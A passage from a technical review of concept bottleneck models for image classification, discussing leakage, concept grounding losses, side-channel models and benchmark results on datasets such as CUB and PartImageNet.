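| Perturbations | 86.5% | 32.9% | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 85.9% | 32.0% | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Without region losses, the box contains the right part about as often as a randomly placed box would. Species accuracy and concept precision, the two usual metrics, are almost the same in every row, so they would not distinguish the first model from the last.

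The comparison with other CBMs somewhat favors EA-CBM. Yan and colleagues located the evidence with Grad-CAM, which for their model gives the positive part of the same map that the grounding loss trains. For most of the other models, Grad-CAM gives an approximation computed from an earlier layer. Yan and colleagues also note that the box is loose enough to count evidence that lies beside the part.

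Accuracy also depends on the image network. With an older CLIP network, a ResNet50, EA-CBM identified 54.3% of the birds, compared with 67.1% for a linear classifier and 60.3% for a sequential CBM. Yan and colleagues did not train that version without the region losses, so it isn't clear whether those losses lowered its accuracy.

The region losses also do not prevent leakage, because the species loss still trains the concept scores and the label predictor receives them unrounded. A "black wings" score can depend entirely on the wings and still encode wing features other than colour that help identify the species.

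### Evidence in the right place can come from elsewhere

Matching and grounding raised localisation from 17.8% to 98.2%, but the scores hardly became more dependent on the right part. Every position in the image network exchanges information with every other, so the vector at the wing can contain information from the head. A model can therefore recognise a goldfinch by its head and still place the evidence for "black wings" on the wings.

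A concept prediction can also depend on the right part of the image when the box misses that part. FunnyBirds contains computer-generated birds assembled from interchangeable parts. Some of its training birds have parts missing, and the labels mark those parts as absent. Without any region losses, the box contained the right part in only 33.2% of cases, yet covering that part caused the larger drop in 92.9%. These images are much simpler than photographs, but the result fits the playing-card experiments of Furby and colleagues, in which varied combinations helped networks learn separate concepts. Training on images in which a concept varies within a class may provide some of the benefit of the perturbation loss.

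Even that loss leaves room for a more elaborate lookup. Let $h(x)$ be the recognised species, $t_j$ its usual value for concept $j$, and $v_j(x)$ equal to 1 if the relevant part is visible and 0 if it is not. The model

$$g_j(x) = t_j(h(x)) \cdot v_j(x)$$

gives a goldfinch a high "black wings" score whenever it finds wings of any colour. Blurring the wings lowers the score, and blurring the tail does not. If the evidence also lies on the wings, the model satisfies all three region losses and passes both the localisation and the removal test.

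A wing-colour score could depend on the wing but not on its colour, and only a goldfinch with wings of another colour would reveal this. Individually labelled images include only a few such birds. Yan and colleagues report no test on images with altered features, so their results show that the scores depend on the right part, but not whether they depend on its colour.

### How many masks are enough

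Outlining every part in thousands of images is expensive, especially if the annotator has to be a radiologist. CUB is easier because it already includes part locations, so a program can draw the squares. Concepts such as the bird's overall size have no region to outline.

Yan and colleagues found that a few masks go a long way:

| CUB training images with region labels | Box contains the part |
|---|---|
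| None | 17.8% |
| 5% (200 images) | 81.7% |
| 10% | 89.3% |
| 25% | 95.3% |
| All | 98.4% |

Limiting concept labels to those same 200 images did more harm. Concept precision fell from 32.0% to 23.0%, although the box still contained the part in 85.5% of cases and species accuracy was 84.9%. The removal test was not repeated with fewer masks, so it is unknown whether 200 images are also enough to make a score depend on the right part, which is harder than locating it.

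The extra computation is modest by current standards. The perturbation loss needs up to five more passes through the network for each sampled image and concept, and the longest training run took 4.6 hours on one GPU.

### Part prototypes without part labels

Some methods try to get local evidence without any region labels. Huang and colleagues suspected that CBMs localise poorly because they average the features of all positions before predicting the concepts. They use part prototypes instead, which are learned vectors $q_m$ meant to represent parts of an object. A prototype's activation is its best match anywhere in the image, and a linear layer predicts the concepts from these activations:

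$$a_m(x) = \max_p\, \text{sim}(F(p), q_m)$$

This helps only if a position in the feature map still describes the same place in the photograph, which deep networks do not guarantee. Huang and colleagues therefore add a cross-layer alignment loss. Let $\phi(F)$ be the table of similarities between every two positions. The loss compares this table for a deep layer with the one for a shallow layer, whose features are closer to the pixels:

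$$L_{\text{CLA}} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \big\|\phi(F^{(e)}_{\text{deep}}) - \phi(F^{(e)}_{\text{shallow}})\big\|^2$$

The index $e$ is the size of the window of neighbouring positions, so the comparison covers both small details and larger parts. Training adjusts only the deep layer to reduce the difference. If a network spread the same "goldfinch" signal over the whole map, its positions would be too similar and the loss would rise. Another loss aligns the feature maps of a photograph and an altered copy, and a further loss makes the regions used to predict concepts more consistent.

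None of these losses requires the model to predict "black wings" from the wings. The linear layer can connect that concept to a prototype for the head, and training with class-level labels encourages this, as the local BagNet scores showed.

Huang and colleagues report that their model greatly improved localisation on five datasets. In Yan and colleagues' less successful version, the model identified 85.6% of CUB's birds, but the box contained the right part in only 27.6% of cases. Covering that part caused the larger drop in 60.2% of cases, less often than for a CEM. Yan and colleagues used a different image network, and Grad-CAM instead of the prototypes' own maps, so their figures may understate how well the original works. Neither group's localisation test changes a bird's features.

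Jeon and colleagues also use prototypes, guided by CLIP and trained with a localisation loss. To check a prototype, they rank all positions by their similarity to it and record the rank of the first one inside the concept's bounding box. A rank of 1 means the best match lies on the right part. If the box is too small to contain any position, the prototype gets no rank. This check also uses ordinary photographs, in which a score inferred from the species can still have its best match in the right place.

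### Sparse maps in SL-CBM

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, produce a map for each concept and combine the maps with the usual CLIP similarities to obtain the scores. Their loss is

$$L = L_Y + 10^4 L_{ca} + 5 \sum_p H\big(\text{softmax}(S(p))\big) + \lambda_c L_{\text{con}}$$

$L_{ca}$ is the average difference between the concept scores and the concept labels after a softmax normalizes each list to sum to 1. $S(p)$ lists the map values of all concepts at position $p$, and $H$ is the entropy. The third term is lowest when each position supports a single concept, so minimizing it makes the maps more distinct. The optional contrastive term $L_{\text{con}}$ makes the concept scores of images from the same class more similar, and its default weight is zero.

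Sparse maps are easier to read, but the entropy term does not favour the right concept at each position. For example, a map for "black wings" that is active only on the head also has low entropy.

RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes, includes outlines of 18 attributes, so concept maps can be checked against them directly. SL-CBM classified 99.1% of the images correctly, and 44.6% of its highlighted area lay inside the right outline, compared with 39.3% for CSS, an earlier CLIP-based model. These overlap scores also count wrong classifications against a model. On the standard overlap measure, which also penalises missing parts of the outlined area, SL-CBM scored 16.2% and CSS 17.1%. SL-CBM's maps are therefore more compact than CSS's, but they do not cover the attributes better.

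On CUB, with a small image network, SL-CBM reached 60.9% accuracy on species and 83.7% on concepts, both higher than the two models it was compared with. The concept measure checks only the top-scoring concepts, taking as many as are truly present. To score the maps on CUB, Zhang and colleagues kept only the highlighted area of the photograph and measured how the probability of the species changed. They did not use part locations, so a map for "black wings" that highlights the face would do well on this test, because the face identifies the species.

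SL-CBM was the only one of the three models that improved when its concepts were corrected, which was attributed to better locality. The improvement does not establish that cause, since a lookup model can also improve when its concepts are corrected. When Yan and colleagues trained SL-CBM with a larger network, the box contained the right body part in 24.3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test the model on images whose concepts differ from those typical of their class.

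### The concept orthogonal loss

In earlier work, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) tried to separate concepts in the network's features instead of in the image. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, they start with a model called coop-CBM, which adds a second species prediction made directly from the features that also produce the concepts. The final species prediction still uses only the concepts. On CUB, coop-CBM reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for a joint CBM and 82.3% for an ordinary network.

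The extra loss encourages the class-before-concept shortcut because it rewards the network for recognising the species in the layer just before the concepts, where that information must be available for a lookup.

The concept orthogonal loss then acts on the same layer. Let $q_i$ be the feature vector of image $i$. For every concept and every pair of images in a batch, the cosine similarity of the two vectors goes into the sum $d_1$ if the images have the same value for that concept and into $d_2$ if they have different values. The loss is

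$$L_{\text{COL}} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda |d_2|$$

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou intended this loss to pull images with the same concept together and push different concepts apart. But each image has a single vector for all its concepts, so one similarity covers all of them. With class-level labels, two goldfinches agree on all 112 concepts, and the loss only pulls their vectors together. If a goldfinch and another bird differ in 20 concepts and agree on the other 92, the loss pushes them apart only when $\lambda$ is above 4.6, provided $d_2$ is positive. Either way, the loss groups birds by how many concepts they share and does not separate wing colour from belly colour within one bird.

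Adding the loss raised accuracy on CUB slightly, to 84.1%. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also report better accuracy than an ordinary network under three kinds of distribution shift, where test images differ from the training images. Such a shift does not necessarily reveal whether a model recognizes the species and infers the concepts from it, because a change such as a new background leaves the link between species and concepts intact.

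### Breaking the link between class and concept

None of these objectives explicitly targets the class-before-concept shortcut. Saralajew and colleagues come closest to describing it in their lookup-table argument, but they propose an audit rather than a loss to prevent it.

One way to check whether a model recognizes a concept or infers it from the class is to test it on classes absent from training, because it has not learned which concepts go with them. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) applies this test to attribute prediction in general and finds that accuracy falls as the training and test categories become less related. This suggests that attribute predictors rely partly on what they have learned about familiar categories. However, unfamiliar categories also look different, so part of the drop may not be due to a shortcut.

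Altering one feature of a familiar bird is a cleaner test, and it could also serve as training data. Suppose $x'$ is a copy of photograph $x$ in which an image editor has changed only concept $j$. A loss aimed directly at the shortcut might then be

$$L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x'),\, 1-c_j\big) + \sum_{i \neq j}\big(g_i(x') - g_i(x)\big)^2$$

The first term penalises the model for not changing its prediction for the altered concept, and the second penalises it for changing its other predictions. If the crown of a Blue Jay is changed to yellow, a lookup model that still recognises the species and gives "blue crown" a probability of 0.97 has a first-term loss of 3.5, while a detector that gives it 0.03 has a loss of 0.03. The loss also penalises the more elaborate lookup that checks whether the crown is visible, because the crown is visible in both the original and the altered picture.

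Good edits are hard to make, as the careful filtering behind SUB shows, and a network might learn a new shortcut from them. If every edited picture contradicts the usual description of its species, the network can learn to detect traces of editing and reverse the value it would otherwise look up from the species. Mixing in pictures in which the editor repainted a crown in its usual colour would prevent this, because traces of editing would no longer indicate that the value had changed.

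## Whether some leakage is worth keeping, and what accuracy costs

A CBM can detect every concept correctly, without leaking, and still classify poorly, because the concepts may not contain enough information to determine the class. Leakage then raises accuracy by supplying extra information. Researchers disagree about whether such leakage is a fault or a sensible compromise.

### Classes that share all their concepts

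A concept set is complete when the image adds no information about the class beyond the true concepts, $I(Y;X|C) = 0$. Verghese and colleagues use a stricter condition, $H(Y|C) = 0$, under which the concepts must determine the class. Only the first definition allows a concept set to be complete when the image itself does not determine the class. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to tell two species apart, an ordinary network does no better than a CBM, so the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy.

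Suppose a dataset contains 60 cats and 40 dogs, the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", and every animal has both. A strict bottleneck passes nothing but the true concept values to the label predictor, which therefore receives (1, 1) for all 100 animals and has to give the same answer each time. Its best answer is "cat", which is right 60% of the time. In general, the highest accuracy a strict bottleneck can reach is

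$$\sum_c p(c)\,\max_y p(y|c)$$

Neither a better fur detector nor a more flexible label predictor can raise this limit. An ordinary network that uses the animals' faces might get 98% right. If a CBM with these two concepts also gets 98% right, at least 38 percentage points of its accuracy come from information that the true concepts do not contain.

The number of concepts is a poor guide to completeness. Adding "four legs" to this set would not help distinguish cats from dogs, since both have them, but adding "retractable claws" would separate almost all the cats from the dogs. Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy-based score that a designer can compute before training to measure how well a concept set suits a dataset.

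### The evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He accepts that leakage can be harmful, but holds that the evidence against it is inconclusive, that real concept sets are usually incomplete, and that corrections can still work despite some leakage.

He objects that researchers who call leaky models uninterpretable seldom define the word in a testable way. He therefore compared a leaky model with a nearly leak-free one on the measures the field already uses. Both had 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. The leaky model was a Hybrid CBM with a side channel of 500 unnamed values, trained with the extra loss $L_{\text{int}}$. The nearly leak-free one was an independently trained CBM.

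The Hybrid CBM identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with average AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the Hybrid CBM's five inputs were also on the independent CBM's list. That is about as many as two independent CBMs trained with different random seeds had in common (4.45). For a Hybrid CBM trained without $L_{\text{int}}$, the average was only 2.01.

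These measures are too weak to show that the two models are equally interpretable. AUC can stay the same even when a score encodes the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* found no strong correlation between concept accuracy and other aspects of concept quality, though it also notes that it is unclear whether leakage should always be avoided.

The list of top weights leaves out the other 517 inputs. If five concepts each have a weight of 1 and the 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.1, the weights total 5 for the concepts and 50 for the unnamed values. Unnamed values also have no fixed scale, so a small weight can multiply a large number. Since the Hybrid CBM predicts concepts no better than the independent one, its advantage of almost 26 points must come from information that the 22 concepts do not express.

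Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that users cannot fully reconstruct how a leaky model reached its prediction, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete. However, explaining why a model answered "cat" doesn't require explaining why the animal is a cat. The strict model in the example answers "cat" because the animal has fur and a tail and most such animals in the data are cats. That explanation is complete, and it shows that the model has no evidence for preferring "cat" in this picture.

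A leaky model displays the same two concepts and gives a confident, correct answer for reasons the user cannot see. If the extra information is inside the named scores, the user cannot even tell which score carries it, and being able to tell was the reason for using a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can still be useful, but the user needs to know how much it leaves out.

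### How incomplete real concept sets are

The strongest part of Espinosa Zarlenga's case is that concept sets are usually incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. Concepts generated by language models do not solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He also cites user studies in which people valued interpretability but put accuracy first. If a hospital has a fixed list of findings and mistakes have serious consequences, it may reasonably reject a model that is 26 points less accurate.

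However, that gap comes from a severe test, in which Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, chosen at random. A designer who can use only a few concepts would choose informative ones, and with class-level labels Chen and colleagues needed only 16 concepts to identify most of the birds.

Low accuracy in a strict model can also be a useful sign that concepts are missing. Allowing leakage removes this sign, so the designer has less reason to look for the concept that would separate cats from dogs. A designer who cares only about accuracy can use an ordinary network.

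### Leakage that survives a correction

On the 22-concept version of CUB, concept embedding models and models with small side channels responded to corrections about as well as independent CBMs, or better, so leakage does not always make corrections useless. Even the joint logit CBMs and large Hybrid CBMs, which hardly responded without $L_{\text{int}}$, improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected them on the full set of 112 concepts. This suggests that the incomplete concept set was part of the problem.

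His two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, have exact definitions. Split the representation of each concept $i$ into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction replaces and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and let $R$ be all the residuals together. The conditions are

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R|C) \approx I(Y;X|C)$$

$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i|R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i|C_{-i})$$

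where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The residual must supply what the concepts lack, and the replaceable part must contribute as much as the true concept would.

If "black wings" is the only concept in the four-species example, 1 bit of information about the species is missing. The table compares two possible side channels, assuming the model detects black wings correctly.

| Side channel stores | $I(Y;R \mid C)$ | Sufficient? | $I(Y;\bar{C} \mid R)$ | Localised? |
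|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill shape | 1 bit | Yes | 1 bit | Yes |
| The species | 1 bit | Yes | 0 | No |

Correcting the wing score can help if the side channel stores bill shape, because the label predictor still depends on that score, but if the side channel stores the species, the predictor can work without it.

His training objective adds $L_{\text{int}}$, the species loss with every concept corrected. After the corrections, the label predictor receives the true concepts and the residual. If it is flexible enough, the lowest value $L_{\text{int}}$ can reach is

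$$H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) - I(Y;R|C)$$

The data fix $H(Y|C)$, so minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ maximises $I(Y;R|C)$, which cannot exceed $I(Y;X|C)$ because the model computes the residual $R$ from the image $X$. The objective therefore encourages sufficiency.

Minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ does not directly encourage localisation, because both side channels in the table bring it to zero, including the one that stores the species. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training will favour the bill-shape solution because neural networks tend to learn simpler functions, and storing the wing colour a second time adds complexity. The overlap in top weights supports this hypothesis, but the ordinary species loss favours storing the species, since a side channel that does so prevents a wrong answer when the model misjudges the wings.

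The method also needs a residual that remains after concepts are corrected, which a plain CBM lacks. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, a dataset of animal species. Joint CBMs with soft scores and $L_{\text{int}}$ were more accurate than independent ones at first, but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts.

Verghese and colleagues proved that, even with a side channel, the two conditions do not make corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga leaves aside the concern that leakage helps models exploit spurious correlations, because ordinary networks do this too. He acknowledges that leakage may make corrections much less effective when the test images differ from the training images. A hospital that buys a new scanner would face this situation.

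### Switching off the side channel

A side channel has an advantage over information hidden in the named scores, because a user can switch it off and see what changes. Debot and Marra (2025) use this to define the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They run the model once as usual and once in "bottleneck mode", where the side channel has the same value for every image, such as its average over the training data. The SIS is the share of images for which both runs predict the same class.

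The score needs a baseline because it can be well above zero even when the side channel decides every case. Suppose the side channel is 1 for each of the 60 cats and 0 for each of the 40 dogs, and the label predictor outputs "cat" when that value is above 0.5. The side channel's average is 0.6, so in bottleneck mode the model labels every animal a cat. The two runs agree on all 60 cats, so the SIS is 60%. The score also has a sampling margin, which for 1,000 test images is about 4 points either way at 95% confidence under the inequality that Debot and Marra use, not the 2 points in their worked example.

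To reduce reliance on the side channel, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\beta\, D\big(p(y|c,z)\,\|\,p(y|c,\bar{z})\big)$$

Here $z$ is the side channel's output for the image, $\bar{z}$ is its fixed value, and $D$ measures how far apart the two predicted class distributions are. Raising $\beta$ makes the model depend more on its concepts but usually lowers its accuracy.

Debot and Marra tested five architectures, including CEMs. They used hard concepts and kept the class loss from changing the concept predictor, which limits leakage through the named scores. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a celebrity was male, young or attractive from the other facial attributes, which are incomplete for these tasks. In another task, the models added two handwritten digits using the digits as concepts, which are complete because they determine the sum.

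Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even for the addition task, where they did not need it. With the penalty, models whose label predictor was a neural network added the digits accurately without the side channel. Models with a linear label predictor were accurate only when they relied on the side channel.

A linear layer can compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present only if the side channel supplies extra inputs, such as "only the first" and "only the second". Choosing a simple label predictor for interpretability can therefore make a model depend more on side-channel inputs that nobody can interpret. A strict bottleneck loses accuracy partly because of the label predictor and partly because of missing concepts.

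The loss of accuracy can also be small. For predicting "young" on CelebA, the most accurate linear model was 84.9% accurate without the penalty and 84.8% with it. In the penalised model, the large weights moved from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair. Debot and Marra chose the most accurate penalised version for this comparison, so a stricter penalty would probably reduce accuracy more.

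The penalty also made models respond better to corrections. But Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well and still take much of its information from the side channel. An intervention curve shows that the concepts affect the prediction, but it doesn't measure how much other information affects it. This weakens the case for using such curves as Espinosa Zarlenga does.

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues can also miss this reliance. If the side channel only copies information from the concepts, the score is high even when the label predictor ignores the concepts themselves. SIS would detect this, but it would not detect that a model infers its concepts from the species, because such a model has an SIS of 100% if it has no side channel.

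### Six models under one protocol

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues compared six models that all use a ResNet-50 as the image network, training each three times. The table below gives their CUB results. They plot the leakage scores (CTL) without listing the values, so the table describes the scores in words. "Evidence in the right region" is the share of positive Grad-CAM evidence that falls inside the area annotated for the concept. The last column uses Bader and colleagues' SUB images of altered birds and gives the share in which the model detected the new attribute.

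| Model | Label predictor receives | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Evidence in the right region | New attribute detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | Soft scores | 70% | 95% | Higher | 28% | 28% |
| CEM | Vectors | 73% | 96% | Higher | 40% | 33% |
| Minimal CBM | Noisy scores | 74% | 72% | Higher | 26% | 33% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 0 or 1 | 72% | 96% | Almost none | 38% | 34% |
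| Stochastic CBM, amortized | 0 or 1 | 73% | 96% | Almost none | 37% | 34% |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 0 or 1 | 73% | 96% | Almost none | 34% | 31% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 73% | – | – | – | – |

On CUB, avoiding leakage barely reduces accuracy. The three models with binary concepts are within a percentage point of the ordinary network's accuracy. This is possible because the dataset's class-level labels identify every species.

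Binary concepts also bring no clear gain in grounding. The CEM has the highest Grad-CAM figure and the minimal CBM the lowest, with all the binary models in between. No model detects the new attribute in much more than a third of cases. Small differences in the Grad-CAM column mean little, because the ranking of the six models under another attribution method, Input×Gradient, is almost uncorrelated with the Grad-CAM ranking (−0.03). A third method, Guided Grad-CAM, puts between 53% and 68% of the evidence in the right region.

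To test how widely each model's evidence is spread across concepts, Alshami and colleagues also removed concepts one after another, starting with those that most affected the correct class, and averaged the accuracy over the process. The average was 46.5% for the CEM and between 7% and 11% for the other five models. A CEM still makes many correct predictions without its most important concepts, so a user who reads only those concepts sees a small part of what supports the prediction.

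The cost of binary concepts becomes visible on the other two datasets, whose concepts are parts of animals and objects:

| Dataset | Concepts | Classes | Binary concepts | Soft scores or vectors | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 200 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 20 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 40 | 158 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Pascal-Part has more than four concepts per class, yet its binary models are far less accurate than the ordinary network. Many of its concepts, such as "head" and "torso", apply to several kinds of animal. But the incompleteness of the concept set cannot explain the whole loss. The three binary models have the same concepts and predict them with 96–97% accuracy, but their task accuracies differ by up to 18 points. Some of the loss must therefore come from how the models learn to use binary concepts, and better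 training methods might reduce it.

Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, grounding and concept purity (how distinctly each prediction matches one true concept) into an "intervention risk", which is lower for the binary models. The name is misleading because the measure adds up properties of the concept scores and does not test what happens when someone corrects them.

They also suggest that high concept accuracy limits leakage. On PartImageNet, leakage fell as they raised the concept loss weight from 0.001 to 1. But even at a weight of 1, the plain CBM, which had 99% concept accuracy, was about 59 percentage points more accurate on the task than a classifier given the true concepts.

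A strict model that is right 10% of the time is useless for this task. The leaky CBM is a workable classifier, but it is six points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the accurate part labels it provides explain little about its class predictions. With so few concepts for so many classes, it is better to add concepts that tell the classes apart.
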